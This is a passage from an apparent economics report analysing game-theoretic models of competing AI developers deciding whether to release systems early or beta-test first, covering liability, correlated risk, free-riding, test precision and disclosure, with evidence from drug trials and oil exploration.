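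Whether firms can escape a FOMO-driven race depends on what they can see of each other. In Choi and colleagues' game, firms choose simultaneously, so neither can reassure the other by waiting first. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm watch its rival. If each sees immediately when the other stops, they never go past a certain level of technology, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. If they find out slowly enough, there are also equilibria in which neither ever stops. Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that would never stop. In the version where stopping together is best from the outset, low trust always leads to disaster, while intermediate trust allows either an immediate stop or a race that ends in disaster.

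The reassurance is weaker for release dates than for the firms in their model. Stopping in the model is permanent, whereas a company that holds back a finished system in March can still release it in April. Its rival sees only that it has not released the system yet. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a firm's new capabilities are also hidden until it deploys them. The longer they stay hidden, the larger the lead the firm can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to break a joint slowdown.

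### What if sharing the market does not halve the damage?

A firm is more willing to release alongside a rival than alone because its expected loss in the first period is half as large. In the perfect-test case, the advantage at stake is Ep whatever the rival does, although the name "fear of missing out" suggests that a firm has more to lose when its rival moves first. Both the FOMO-driven race and the race in the example depend on the halved loss, which assumes that a firm with half the market pays half the liability.

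The assumption is reasonable for some harms. A system that gives dangerous medical advice will injure about half as many people if half as many use it. Other harms depend little on the number of customers. If an AI system can help someone build a biological weapon, one determined user is enough to cause the harm, and a second unsafe system on the market gives that person another place to get help.

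Choi and colleagues do not work out what happens if each unsafe system causes its full liability, but it takes only one change to their formulas. A firm that releases alongside its rival still collects half the profit, and now pays L instead of L/2 if its system is unsafe. Its incentive to join becomes:

Es − (1 − λ)/2 + Ep

In the example with k = 0.8, this is −0.10 − 0.225 + 0.135, or −0.19. Only the payoff when both release early has changed:

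| The firm's payoff, with full liability | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 0.225 | 0.090 |
| Firm releases early | 0.260 | −0.100 |

A firm still does better to release early if its rival waits, but it now does better to wait if its rival releases early. In equilibrium, only one firm now releases early, while the other tests. Their joint profit is 0.35, below the 0.45 they would make if both waited.

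Each firm would like to go first, but the game doesn't determine which one does. If they can't settle this between themselves, another possible equilibrium is that each releases early with a probability of about 16%. Both then release early about 2% of the time, and neither does about 71% of the time. If liability is halved, both release early every time.

Full liability rules out the FOMO-driven race when tests are perfect. A rival's release reduces a firm's incentive to release by (1 − λ)/2, half the profit it could expect from the first period, so a firm that would not release alone would not release alongside a rival either. The ordinary race also disappears if δ is 1 or less and Es is negative. Even if risks are perfectly correlated and the first firm takes the whole market, Ep can't exceed δ(1 − λ)/2, which is not enough to cover both the lost profit and the expected loss.

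In the example, both firms again release early despite full liability once the future is long enough that δ exceeds about 2.4. This threshold is not high, since δ could be about 8 if a beta test takes three months and a successful system then sells for two years. The result that two firms may race is therefore fairly robust for products with long lives, but the FOMO-driven race requires liability that shrinks when the firms share the market.

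In the example with δ = 1, both firms still release early as long as each pays less than about 65% of L when they share the market, so the payment need not fall by as much as half. A court that couldn't tell which of two similar systems had done the damage might divide the bill between the firms. Bankruptcy could have a similar effect, because a company can't pay out more than it owns, and it may own less if it has shared the market.

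*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studies a game in which a player can lose only its winnings. A player who is always unsafe wins 121.6 points against one who is always safe, but only 68 against another unsafe player. In either case it loses everything with probability p, so it loses 44% less in a disaster when its rival is also unsafe. Two safe players earn 59 each, and a safe player facing an unsafe one earns 5.4. If players must choose one of these two strategies for the whole game, the same three zones appear. Both play unsafe when p is below about 0.515, both play safe when it is above 0.921, and either outcome is stable in between. The middle zone is so wide because a safe player left behind by an unsafe one earns almost nothing.

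In other models, a competitor has even less to lose by joining a race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) considers two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated programme, where accelerating improves a country's chance of being first. Both countries suffer a loss c if either accelerates, and the loss is no larger if both do. Suppose that coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 75%. Its expected prize, before subtracting c, then rises from 6 to 8. If c is 1, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. If c is 3, restraint by both countries is an equilibrium, but so is racing, because a country whose rival has accelerated will suffer the loss anyway and can improve its chance of winning by accelerating too.

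Restraint never becomes dominant in that one-shot game, however large c is, but with halved liability both firms wait once the risk is high enough. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second accelerating country added to the danger. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a follower adds no risk, since only the leader's technology determines it. This is plausible for a disaster that strikes when anyone crosses a certain technical threshold, but less so for two separately built systems, either of which could fail on its own.

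*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models a race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all the mental work people do) in which a catastrophe hurts leader and follower equally. The harm reduces the payoffs from leading and following by the same amount, so it cancels out when a player compares the two, and a larger catastrophe does nothing to slow the race. Tan finds that a sufficiently large private liability, which only the player that deploys must pay, would stop players from deploying at an expected loss. A firm's decision depends much less on the size of the disaster than on how much of the harm it could avoid by waiting.

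A firm may also cause the full harm without paying for it. In Qi (2026), *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, market shares follow nearly the same rule as in the two-firm game here, and whoever releases first gets more than half. Social welfare includes the full harm from each release, however the firms divide the market, but the firms' profits include none of it, so the harm does not restrain them. The same could happen in the example with k = 0.8 if each firm's liability is halved but the damage is not. Both firms would still release early. With C = 1 and D = 4, society's expected loss would rise from 1.3 to 3.5, because the second system would add its own damage without adding any customers.

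## How does correlated risk change the decision?

In the example where a race was certain, the two firms' systems were perfectly correlated. If the systems had been independent and everything else the same, both firms might have waited. Correlation makes it more likely that both systems are safe, so a firm that releases early is more likely to face a competitor later and gains more from its head start. But correlation can also slow firms down, because a firm learns more from its rival's release when their systems are similar, so it may prefer to let the rival go first.

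Two independent systems differ in safety with probability 2λ(1 − λ). Choi and colleagues represent correlation by taking a share ρ of these mismatched cases and splitting it equally between the two matched ones:

| Case | Probability | λ = 0.55, ρ = 0 | λ = 0.55, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | (1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ) | 20.25% | 45% |
| Only the firm's own safe | (1 − ρ)λ(1 − λ) | 24.75% | 0% |
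| Only the rival's safe | (1 − ρ)λ(1 − λ) | 24.75% | 0% |
| Both unsafe | λ² + ρλ(1 − λ) | 30.25% | 55% |

### A larger gain from being first

With a perfect test, the gain from preemptive entry, Ep, is proportional to P, the probability that both systems are safe. Take the earlier example again, with a risk of 55%, k = 0.8 and L = δ = 1. Moving from independence to perfect correlation raises P from 0.2025 to 0.45, and Ep from about 0.061 to 0.135. The expected loss from a first period alone on the market is 0.10 in both cases. A race is possible once Ep exceeds half of that loss and certain once it exceeds all of it, so two firms with independent systems are in between:

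| The firm's payoff, ρ = 0 | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 0.349 | 0.288 |
| Firm releases early | 0.310 | 0.299 |

When ρ is below about 0.53, each firm does better to match its rival's choice, whether that is to wait or to release early. As ρ rises, releasing alone becomes more attractive compared with waiting, and above about 0.53 both firms release early whatever they expect of each other.

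Correlation reduces what each firm earns even if both wait. Each earns 0.349 when the systems are independent but only 0.225 when they are perfectly correlated, because neither can then be the only firm with a safe system. Users also lose, since the probability that at least one system is safe falls from about 70% to 45%.

In this model, the expected harm from a race does not depend on the correlation ρ, because ρ does not change each system's own risk. Choi and colleagues mention that a fault in a widely used AI model could disrupt finance, healthcare and other sectors at once, but their payoffs treat two simultaneous failures as no worse than two separate ones. If simultaneous failures are worse, correlation does more harm than their model shows.

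Correlation has very little effect on the race when the risk is low. It can multiply P by at most 1/(1 − λ), which is 2.2 at a risk of 55% but only 1.01 at a risk of 1%. With L = 1 and k = 0.8, going from independence to perfect correlation raises the highest risk at which a race is certain from 53.3% to 56.5%. With L = 100, that threshold rises only from 1.280% to 1.283%. Similar technology does make a race more likely, as Choi and colleagues say, but with a perfect test and a heavy liability, two firms with unrelated systems would race almost as readily as two firms with identical ones.

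### What a rival's release reveals

Correlation also lets a firm learn about its own system from its rival. The examples so far leave out this effect because a firm with a perfect test has nothing to learn that way. Suppose instead that the test catches 75% of unsafe systems, the risk is 60% and ρ is 0.5. Out of 100 pairs of systems, both are safe in 28 and both are unsafe in 48. Only the firm's own system is safe in 12, and only the rival's is safe in the other 12.

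If the firm had only its own clean test to go on, it would put the risk at 27%. If it has also watched its rival release early, its estimate depends on what happened:

- The rival's system proves safe in 40 of the 100 pairs. The firm's own is safe in 28 of these and unsafe in 12, and its test misses 3 of the 12. A clean test therefore leaves a risk of 3 in 31, or about 10%.
- The rival's system proves unsafe in 60 pairs. The firm's own is safe in 12 of these and unsafe in 48, and its test misses 12 of the 48. A clean test leaves a risk of 12 in 24, or 50%.

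In general, the firm first replaces its prior risk λ with r, which is λ(1 − ρ) if the rival's system was safe and λ + ρ(1 − λ) if it was unsafe. It then updates r on its own clean test in the usual way, which gives r(1 − β)/(1 − βr).

With L = 1, a firm stops releasing when the risk reaches 50%, and in this example the rival's failure raises the risk to exactly that level. If ρ were above 0.5, the firm would drop its system after seeing the rival fail. If ρ were below 0.5, it would release whether the rival failed or succeeded, so what it learned from watching would be worth nothing to it.

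A firm with more to lose (a higher L) responds to what it learns from its rival at a lower correlation ρ. It drops the system when ρ is above about 0.17 if L = 2, and when ρ is above about 0.024 if L = 100 and the prior risk is 1.5%. Learning from a rival can therefore matter a great deal at levels of risk where correlation hardly affects the gain from being first.

### Is a rival's failure good news or bad news?

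When a rival's system fails, the firm that waited can have the whole market, but it is less likely to have a safe system to sell. With a risk of 60%, a 75% test, k = 0.6 and L = δ = 1, its expected profit in the second period, averaged over its own test results, is:

| Risk correlation | If the rival's system proved safe | If the rival's system proved unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
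| ρ = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| ρ = 1 | 0.40 | 0 |

If the systems are independent, the firm does better when its rival fails. At a correlation of about 0.19, the rival's success and failure are worth the same to the firm. Above that, the firm does better when its rival succeeds, even though the firm then gets only 40% of the market.

The top row suggests a reason for waiting other than learning, which Choi and colleagues call free-riding on the rival's exit. Suppose that the systems are independent, the risk is 60%, the test catches 80% of unsafe systems, and being first is worth almost nothing (k = 0.51). Each firm earns 0.220 if both release early and 0.207 if both wait. If only one releases early, it earns 0.098 and the firm that waits earns 0.223. Waiting earns more whatever the rival does, so both firms wait. Each would like the other to release early, because an early release is certain to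 remove an unsafe rival from the market, while a test removes it only 80% of the time.

This result makes little difference to the firms' payoffs and is sensitive to market share. Waiting lowers each firm's payoff by only 0.013 compared with both releasing, and both releasing early is an equilibrium again once an early firm keeps more than about 54% of the market.

Drug development shows how firms react to rivals' failures in practice. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, followed 10,639 drug projects in phase II trials, usually the first major test of whether a drug works, between 1997 and 2014. A project here is one drug for one disease. Two projects share a technology if the drugs act on the same biological target in the same way. Krieger compared how often firms dropped their own projects in the two quarters after a rival's failure with how often they dropped projects of the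 same age and for the same disease without such recent news:

| The rival project that failed | Change in the rate at which firms dropped their own |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same technology | +109% |
| Different disease, same technology | +17% |
| Same disease, different technology | No significant change |

In the first row, a firm that has lost a direct competitor is twice as likely to give up, because the bad news about the technology outweighs the benefit of less competition. The third row is the closest to independent risks, and there losing a competitor made firms more likely to continue only if they had few competitors to begin with.

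One of Krieger's examples began in 2018, when the drug company Incyte announced that a cancer drug that blocked an enzyme called IDO had failed. NewLink Genetics stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug and cited Incyte's failure. Bristol-Myers stopped three trials of another IDO drug, which it had obtained in a $1.25 billion acquisition.

Firms dropped an average of only 1.2% of projects per quarter, so even when a close rival's failure doubled that rate, the great majority of projects continued. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because firms abandon some projects without announcing it. Firms also seem to rely less on rivals' results once they have good evidence of their own, as the formula for updating implies. They showed no significant response to phase II failures when their own projects were in phase III, the last and largest stage of trials.

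Krieger's data show that firms learn from rivals but provide little evidence on whether they wait in order to learn. A drug firm uses up the life of its patents while it waits, so it has little reason to do so. Krieger found signs of the opposite. Projects with many rivals using the same technology were about 24% more likely to end at any given point in phase II, which suggests that firms start riskier projects when they expect to learn from others along the way and can quit early. The model of Choi and colleagues cannot capture this effect, because two firms that release in the same period also learn their results at the same time.

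### Why both firms may wait

Free-riding on experimentation is easiest to see when the systems are perfectly correlated. One early release then reveals everything about both. If it goes well, the firm that waited can follow without any risk, and if it goes badly, that firm drops its system at no cost. With a risk of 60%, a 75% test, k = 0.6 and L = δ = 1, the payoffs are:

| The firm's payoff, ρ = 1 | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
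|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 0.069 | 0.160 |
| Firm releases early | 0.040 | 0.100 |

Each firm does better by waiting, whatever its rival does, so both wait and earn 0.069 each. This is a case of insufficient entry, because each would have earned 0.10 if both had released early.

Each number follows from the probabilities that both systems are safe (0.4) or both unsafe (0.6). A firm that releases alone earns the full profit of 0.4 in the first period and 60% of it, or 0.24, in the second. Subtracting its expected liability of 0.6 leaves 0.04. The firm that watches earns the other 40%, or 0.16, in the second period and has no liability. If both release, they share a profit of 0.8 over the two periods and a liability of 0.6.

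If both firms wait, each runs its own test and keeps the result private. An unsafe pair of systems causes harm unless both tests catch the fault. Both tests catch it with probability 0.75², or about 56%, so nearly 44% of unsafe pairs lead to a disaster, even though each test misses only a quarter of unsafe systems. The firms' joint profit is 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.4375, or 0.1375.

One early release would raise joint profit to 0.20, and a second would add nothing because it would reveal the same thing. Compared with both waiting, the firm that releases first loses 0.029 and the firm that watches gains 0.091, so both would be better off if the watching firm paid the other any amount between these two figures.

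Firms would still free-ride without the assumption that sharing the market halves each firm's liability. With full liability for each unsafe system, each firm would earn 0.05 if both waited and lose 0.20 if both released. Each would still do better to wait whatever its rival did, and their combined earnings would still be highest if exactly one went first.

With the other numbers unchanged, the prior risk determines the outcome:

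| Prior risk | What the firms do | What would earn them most together |
|---|---|---|
| Below 54.5% | Both release early | Early release |
| 54.5% to 58.5% | One releases early and the other waits | Early release |
| 58.5% to 64% | Both wait | Early release |
| 64% to 69.6% | Both wait | Both waiting |

In the second row, the firms still have to decide which of them releases first. At a risk of 56%, the leader earns 0.144 and the follower 0.176, so each would rather follow. If they can't agree and each releases early with the probability that makes the other indifferent between releasing early and waiting (about 74%), there is a 7% chance that both wait.

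Heavier liability moves these ranges to lower risks but does not eliminate them. With L = 100 and a risk between 1.39% and 1.75%, both firms wait even though early release would earn them more.

A larger first-mover advantage can offset each firm's temptation to wait and let its rival experiment. With k = 0.8 and a risk of 60%, a lone releaser earns 0.12 and the firm that watches earns 0.08. Both firms now release early and earn 0.10 each, the best they can do together. The same desire to be first led to a losing race when tests were perfect.

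Society may not benefit from solving the problem. In this example, if consumers gain as much from a safe system as firms do (C = 1), early release is better for society than testing first only when the social harm D is below about 2.4. At D = 4, society's expected loss is 0.8 from early release and 0.25 from testing first, so having neither system would be best. "Insufficient" here refers to the firms' profits. If a catastrophe would mostly harm others, two firms that each wait for the other may do less harm than two that cooperate.

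### How much correlation does free-riding require?

The formulas of Choi and colleagues also cover the cases between independence and perfect correlation. With a risk of 60%, a 75% test and k = 0.6, a firm's payoffs are:

| Risk correlation | Both wait | Firm waits, rival releases | Firm releases, rival waits | Both release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | 0.181 | 0.190 | 0.112 | 0.220 |
| ρ = 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.100 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
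| ρ = 0.75 | 0.097 | 0.130 | 0.058 | 0.130 |
| ρ = 1 | 0.069 | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.100 |

No firm wants to release alone in any of these cases, but correlation changes how a firm responds to a rival that releases early. As the correlation ρ rises from 0 to 0.5, the advantage of joining the rival over waiting grows from 0.03 to 0.06, because a firm that waits becomes less likely to end up with the only safe system. Above 0.5, a firm that waits and sees its rival fail abandons its own system, so waiting begins to save it money. The advantage of joining then shrinks, reaches zero at ρ = 0.75, and becomes a disadvantage at higher correlations.

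The firms can therefore reach the outcome that is best for them only if the correlation is below 0.75 and each expects the other to release. Above 0.75, each would leave the experiment to the other. This threshold is high in this example, but it depends on the other numbers, above all on the quality of the test, which largely determines whether correlation leads to a race or a stalemate.

### Waiting for a neighbour to drill

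The best evidence that firms wait for each other comes from oil exploration. When a firm drills a well, both it and the firms with tracts nearby learn whether its tract contains oil. *Asymmetric information, information externalities, and efficiency* (Hendricks and Kovenock, 1989) models two firms that hold neighbouring tracts with the same amount of oil and have two periods in which to drill. This game is similar to the release game with ρ = 1, except that drilling first takes nothing from the neighbour. Hendricks and Kovenock assume that any first-mover advantage is small compared with the gain from following.

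They find that when the prospects look good, both firms may drill at once, although one well would have been enough to inform both. When the prospects are marginal, the firms may drill too few wells.

Their model also includes a reason for excessive waiting that the release game lacks. Each firm has a seismic survey that the other can't see. A firm that sees its neighbour wait concludes that the neighbour's survey results were probably poor, and the neighbour reasons the same way. Both can become so pessimistic that they never drill, even when the two surveys together would have justified a well. Two AI developers with private doubts could discourage each other in the same way, but Choi and colleagues rule this out by assuming that both firms have the same prior risk and no private information before they choose.

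The American government leases offshore tracts for five years, and a firm that has not drilled by then loses the lease. Hendricks and Kovenock report that between 1954 and 1970, firms let their leases on 308 tracts off Texas and Louisiana, 29% of the sample, expire without drilling a well. The firms had paid an average of $800,000 for each, in 1972 dollars. They had either learned something discouraging after the sale or bought the leases partly for the chance to learn from others' wells.

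Abandoned leases alone can't show that firms were waiting for each other, so *The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts* (Hendricks and Porter, 1996) looks at when firms drilled. Its calculation for two neighbours shows why firms are so tempted to wait. The paper puts the average value of drilling a tract at $3.65 million, so at an interest rate of 1% a quarter, a quarter's delay costs about $36,500. If the neighbour drills during that quarter, there is roughly an even chance that its well is dry, which would save the firm from spending $1.5 million on its own well, so the information is worth about $750,000. The firm should therefore be willing to wait if there is even a 5% chance that its neighbour will drill that quarter. If each firm drills with that probability every quarter, there is about a 15% chance that neither drills before the last quarter of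 the lease.

Drilling on 2,255 leases sold between 1954 and 1979 largely followed the pattern this theory predicts. The rate at which firms drilled the remaining tracts fell until the end of the third year, rose slowly, and then jumped just before the leases expired. Firms never drilled 24.3% of the tracts. Real oil and gas prices hardly changed for most of the period, so the firms probably weren't just waiting for a better price. Drilling takes about three months, and in the model a single owner of two neighbouring tracts would have had no reason to delay beyond the second quarter.

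Hendricks and Porter also found signs that small groups can avoid the problem. In areas with ten or fewer leases from the same sale, drilling ended before the final year about 65% of the time, while in larger areas it usually continued into the fifth year. However, firms responded less strongly to successful wells nearby than the theory suggests, possibly because they learned of the results late.

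Hodgson (2024), in *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry*, estimated the effects of free-riding using data on wells in the British part of the North Sea from 1964 to 1990. The chances of success on neighbouring blocks, about 18 kilometres apart, had a correlation of 0.47. (This is not quite the same as ρ, which is the correlation between outcomes rather than chances.) In simulations with the estimated model, removing the incentive to free-ride brought exploration forward by about a year and a half and raised the industry's surplus by 52%.

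These gains would not carry over to AI, even if developers waited for each other just as much. The firm that drills a dry well bears the loss, and faster exploration counts as a benefit in the simulations. But an unsafe AI release can harm people who had no part in the decision, so a delay of a year and a half might be worthwhile.

Hodgson's results on secrecy may be more relevant. British rules let a firm keep the results of a well confidential for about five years, although Hodgson estimates that rivals found out anyway 64% of the time. Letting firms see all of each other's results, while keeping their incentive to free-ride unchanged, raised the surplus by 24%, because firms stopped drilling in places that others already knew to be poor. When firms could also adjust how long they waited, a shorter and a longer secrecy period both did better than five years. Among the options Hodgson tried,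 having no secrecy period was best, with a gain of 28%.

AI developers in the release game have the same problem with their private tests. In the example with perfect correlation, suppose that both firms wait, share their results and release only if both tests are clean. If the tests err independently, they both miss an unsafe pair only 6% of the time, and each firm earns 0.181, compared with 0.10 from a joint early release. But the firms may not report honestly. A firm with a clean test could claim to have found a fault so that its rival stays out of the market, then keep all the customers. Hendricks and Kovenock found that oil firms may keep quiet even when they can prove what their surveys show, because a firm that hopes to buy its neighbour's lease cheaply does not want to reveal good news.

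## Does better beta testing make firms wait?

A better beta test makes waiting more profitable, but two competing firms may still release early. With L = δ = 1 and a risk of 54%, a firm with no rival releases immediately if its test catches fewer than about 85% of unsafe systems, and tests first if the test catches more. At the same risk, two competing firms may both release immediately even if each has a perfect test.

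### The same two firms with different tests

Suppose that the two firms have perfectly correlated systems (ρ = 1), that the risk is 54%, and that an early firm keeps 60% of the market. In the model of Choi and colleagues, each firm earns 0.190 if both release early. If only one does, it earns 0.196 and the firm that waits earns 0.184. None of these payoffs depends on the quality of the test, because a single release shows both firms whether their systems are safe. The test matters only if both wait:

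| Test precision (β) | Each firm's payoff if both wait | What the firms do | What would earn them most together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.112 | Both release early | Early release |
| 92.5% | 0.191 | Both release early | Both waiting |
| 95% | 0.204 | Both wait or both release early | Both waiting |
| 100% | 0.230 | Both wait or both release early | Both waiting |

Both firms release early with either test, but the better test turns this into a race to the bottom. With the 75% test, early release is best for each firm and for the two together. With the 92.5% test, each would earn slightly more if both waited, but either could earn even more by releasing while the other waited, so both release.

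At 95%, a firm that expects its rival to wait will wait too. But if it expects its rival to release, it still earns more by releasing (0.190) than by waiting (0.184), and better testing cannot change either payoff. The FOMO-driven race therefore remains possible even with perfect tests.

Waiting becomes the better joint plan when test precision reaches about 92.3%, well above the 85% at which a single firm would switch to waiting. The joint threshold is higher because two unsafe systems do no harm only if both firms' private tests catch the fault. For both tests to catch it 85% of the time, each must catch it about 92.3% of the time.

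With the 92.5% test available, each firm loses only about 0.001 from the race, but society may lose a lot. If consumers gain as much from a safe system as the firms do (C = 1) and society loses 4 in a disaster (D = 4), society loses 0.32 on average from early release, whatever the quality of the test. If both firms waited, society would lose 0.03 with the 75% test and gain 0.61 with the 92.5% test. Society misses that gain because the firms release early instead of using the better test.

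Improving the test beyond 95% still makes firms that are unsure of each other more likely to wait. With the 95% test, a firm should release early if it sees more than a 56% chance that its rival will. With a perfect test, that threshold rises to 85%.

A larger first-mover advantage can cancel this benefit. If a firm that releases early while its rival waits keeps 80% of the market, it earns 0.288, more than the 0.230 it would get if both firms waited and had perfect tests. Both firms then release early, however good the tests are.

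As before, the FOMO-driven race disappears if each unsafe system costs its firm the full L. A firm would lose 0.08 on average by joining an early rival, so it waits. With k = 0.6, one firm releases early while the tests are poor, and both wait once the tests catch more than about 94%. Better testing therefore does more to make firms wait when they can't reduce their liability by releasing alongside a rival.

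### When a better test lowers profits

At a higher risk, a better test can make firms wait too readily. Suppose that the risk is 60% and everything else stays the same:

| Test precision (β) | What the firms do | Joint profit | Highest possible joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | One releases early and the other waits | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 75% | Both wait | 0.138 | 0.200 |
| 90% | Both wait | 0.286 | 0.286 |

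With the 65% test, a firm whose rival waits earns 0.040 by releasing and 0.027 by waiting, so one firm goes first and the other learns from it. The 75% test raises the payoff from waiting to 0.069, so neither firm will go first, as in the earlier case of free-riding. The better test therefore reduces their joint profit by almost a third.

Further improvement solves the problem without changing what the firms do, because they are already waiting, and waiting becomes the best joint plan once the tests catch more than about 82%.

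If a disaster would mostly harm others, though, society may be better off in the middle row than in the top one.

A better test also makes a firm rely less on its rival's experience. When the risk is 60%, a firm with a clean result drops its system after a rival's failure only if the correlation is above 0.5 with a 75% test, or above about 0.77 with a 90% test.

### Which distortion occurs at which level of risk?

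Choi and colleagues map the possible distortions for L = δ = 1 and risks above 50%. (Below 50%, both firms release early, and this also maximises their joint profit.) As the risk rises, the outcome moves from a race to the bottom, to insufficient entry, to no distortion. At the highest risks, neither firm releases early, whether they compete or cooperate. The size of the first-mover advantage determines where the race gives way to insufficient entry:

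| Early firm's share (k) | Race to the bottom | Insufficient entry | No distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50% to 54.5% | 54.5% to 73.2% | Above 73.2% |
| 0.7 | 50% to 58.3% | 58.3% to 73.2% | Above 73.2% |
| 0.9 | 50% to 64.3% | 64.3% to 73.2% | Above 73.2% |

In a range headed "race to the bottom" or "insufficient entry", that distortion occurs for only some combinations of test precision and correlation. The example with a risk of 54% and k = 0.6 is in the race range, but with the 75% test the firms do what is best for them. The map also leaves out races driven by FOMO, which can occur in the "insufficient entry" range too, and even when the systems are independent.

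The boundary between the race and insufficient entry comes from a firm's choice between joining an early rival and watching it. Suppose the systems are perfectly correlated. A firm that joins earns a total profit of 1 over the two periods if the systems are safe, while a firm that watches earns 1 − k. Joining therefore brings k more in profit if they are safe and costs half a unit of liability if they are not. It is worthwhile when:

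k(1 − λ) > λ/2

At k = 0.7, the two sides are equal when the risk is 58.3%. Below that risk, a firm would rather release alongside its rival than watch, even though it would learn everything by watching. Above it, a firm prefers to watch if the correlation is high enough, so free-riding becomes possible.

With a liability of 100 instead of 1, the boundary for perfectly correlated systems and k = 0.7 falls to about 1.4%.

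A larger first-mover advantage, k, can turn insufficient entry into a race. At a risk of 60%, this happens once k exceeds 0.75. If the risk is above two thirds, no increase in k can do this, because an early firm can't keep more than the whole market.

A higher risk correlation (ρ) makes races more likely where they occur. With a risk of 54%, k = 0.6 and the 92.5% test, a race is certain only when ρ is above about 0.84. Below that, it is also an equilibrium for both firms to wait. A higher ρ usually makes insufficient entry more likely where it occurs, because a firm learns more by watching its rival. This doesn't hold when the higher correlation also makes waiting the best joint plan, because the firms are then right to wait.

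The effect of test precision, β, is mostly non-monotonic, meaning that a better test can first cause a distortion and then remove it. With a poor test, the firms should release early and often do. With an excellent test, they should wait, and they do if they trust each other. Distortions arise at intermediate precision. The test may be good enough to make waiting best for the pair but not good enough to stop one firm from releasing alone. Or it may be good enough to discourage both firms from releasing first but not good enough to replace what they would learn from a release.

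In one part of the map, better tests only make a race more likely. If the risk is close to 50% and the first-mover advantage is large, both firms release early however good the test is. At a risk of 52%, this happens once an early firm keeps more than about 67% of the market. A better test makes waiting more valuable to the firms together, but neither chooses to wait. A law requiring both firms to test would remove the option of releasing early.

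### Who sees the test results?

In all these examples, each firm keeps its test results private. Sharing them honestly would have much the same effect as improving the tests. In the example with a risk of 54%, two firms that share results from tests with a 75% catch rate each earn 0.213 when both wait, as much as they would with private tests that had a 97% catch rate. Waiting becomes an equilibrium, but so does the FOMO-driven race, because sharing doesn't help a firm whose rival has decided not to wait.

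Disclosure can also speed up a race. *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) studies firms that compete to invest in the same project, where the first to invest takes the whole reward. The project is either good or bad for everyone, and investment is irreversible. Each firm runs its own free test, which may reveal at any moment that the project is bad but can never prove that it is good.

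When firms keep their failures private, a firm about to win the race has reason to worry that its rivals held back because they found a fault. This *winner's curse*, in which winning suggests that the prize is worth less than it seemed, makes firms wait longer. If firms disclose their failures, the worry disappears and each firm learns faster, so they invest sooner.

In one of the paper's numerical examples, two firms compete for a project that has a 50% chance of being good, costs 0.7 and pays 1 if it is good. A test of a bad project finds the fault at a rate of 0.8 per unit of time. If firms disclose every failure, they invest at time 0.53 unless a fault has appeared. If they disclose none, nobody invests before time 1.06. But with or without disclosure, out of 100 projects, the firms eventually invest in all 50 good ones and, on average, about 21 of the 50 bad ones.

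This happens because competition drives firms to invest as soon as they expect to break even, which is when the project is 70% likely to be good. Disclosure gets them to 70% sooner, so they invest earlier without being any more certain. Firms that chose their investment date together would benefit from disclosure, since none of them would need to hurry.

Bobtcheff and colleagues add that a planner who fears bad projects more than the firms do would prefer failures to stay private, because secrecy delays investment. With the numbers above, this applies if society's gain from a good project is less than three sevenths of its loss from a bad one. This is a weak argument for secrecy about AI risks, because the same number of bad projects go ahead and the planner benefits only because the harm comes later. The argument would be stronger if the delay also gave people time to prepare, but the model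 doesn't include this.

The result that disclosure has no effect on total profit requires identical firms and a winner who takes everything. If one firm discloses more than the other, the more secretive firm has an advantage, because it learns from its rival's failures and reveals less about its own. Suppose the project costs 0.6 instead of 0.7, and one firm discloses every failure while the other discloses none. Before any rewards for disclosure, the secretive firm expects to earn about 0.067 and the open firm nothing, so neither has a good reason to be the only one that discloses.

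Suppose two firms differ in openness and each becomes more open by the same amount. With a project cost of 0.6, this always lowers their total profit if the loser of the race gets less than 0.1 from a good project. If the loser gets more, some increase in openness can raise total profit. In the release game, a latecomer keeps a share of 1 − k, or 40% in the examples with k = 0.6. Disclosure is therefore more likely to help in the release game than in a race where the loser gets nothing, though the two models differ too much for the 0.1 threshold to carry over.

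Secrecy can also make firms hurry. In Bai's model, where even a rival's decision to commit is hidden, players are more anxious to commit first and tend to study less. In the model of Bobtcheff and colleagues, firms see a rival's investment at once, so a firm that has seen none knows it can still be first. The general release of an AI system is equally visible, but a rival's decision to start a large training run may not be, and secrecy at that stage could make firms hurry.

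### Will competing firms pay for good tests?

The precision of a test depends partly on what a firm spends on it. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models firms that choose how to divide their resources between developing a product and investigating its harms. Any finding about harm becomes public. More research into harms makes a finding more likely, but makes the firm less likely to complete the product and win the market.

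With two firms, each spends less on risk research than a firm with no rival would, for two reasons. Research weakens a firm in the contest for the market, and the other firm may make the discovery anyway. However, two smaller efforts can still add up to more than one large one. In a numerical example, a firm with no rival puts 47.5% of its resources into risk research and has a 47.5% chance of finding the harm. The result with two firms depends on how much luck decides the winner, which the paper measures by the spread of random shocks to the contest:

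| Spread of the shocks | Each firm's share for risk research | Chance that at least one finds the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 9.5% | 18.2% |
| 1.25 | 23.5% | 41.5% |
| 1.75 | 29.2% | 49.9% |
| 2.00 | 30.8% | 52.1% |

When luck matters little, a firm that gives up even a little development may lose the market, so it does hardly any risk research. Giving up some development makes less difference when luck matters a lot, and two firms together are then more likely to find the harm than one alone.

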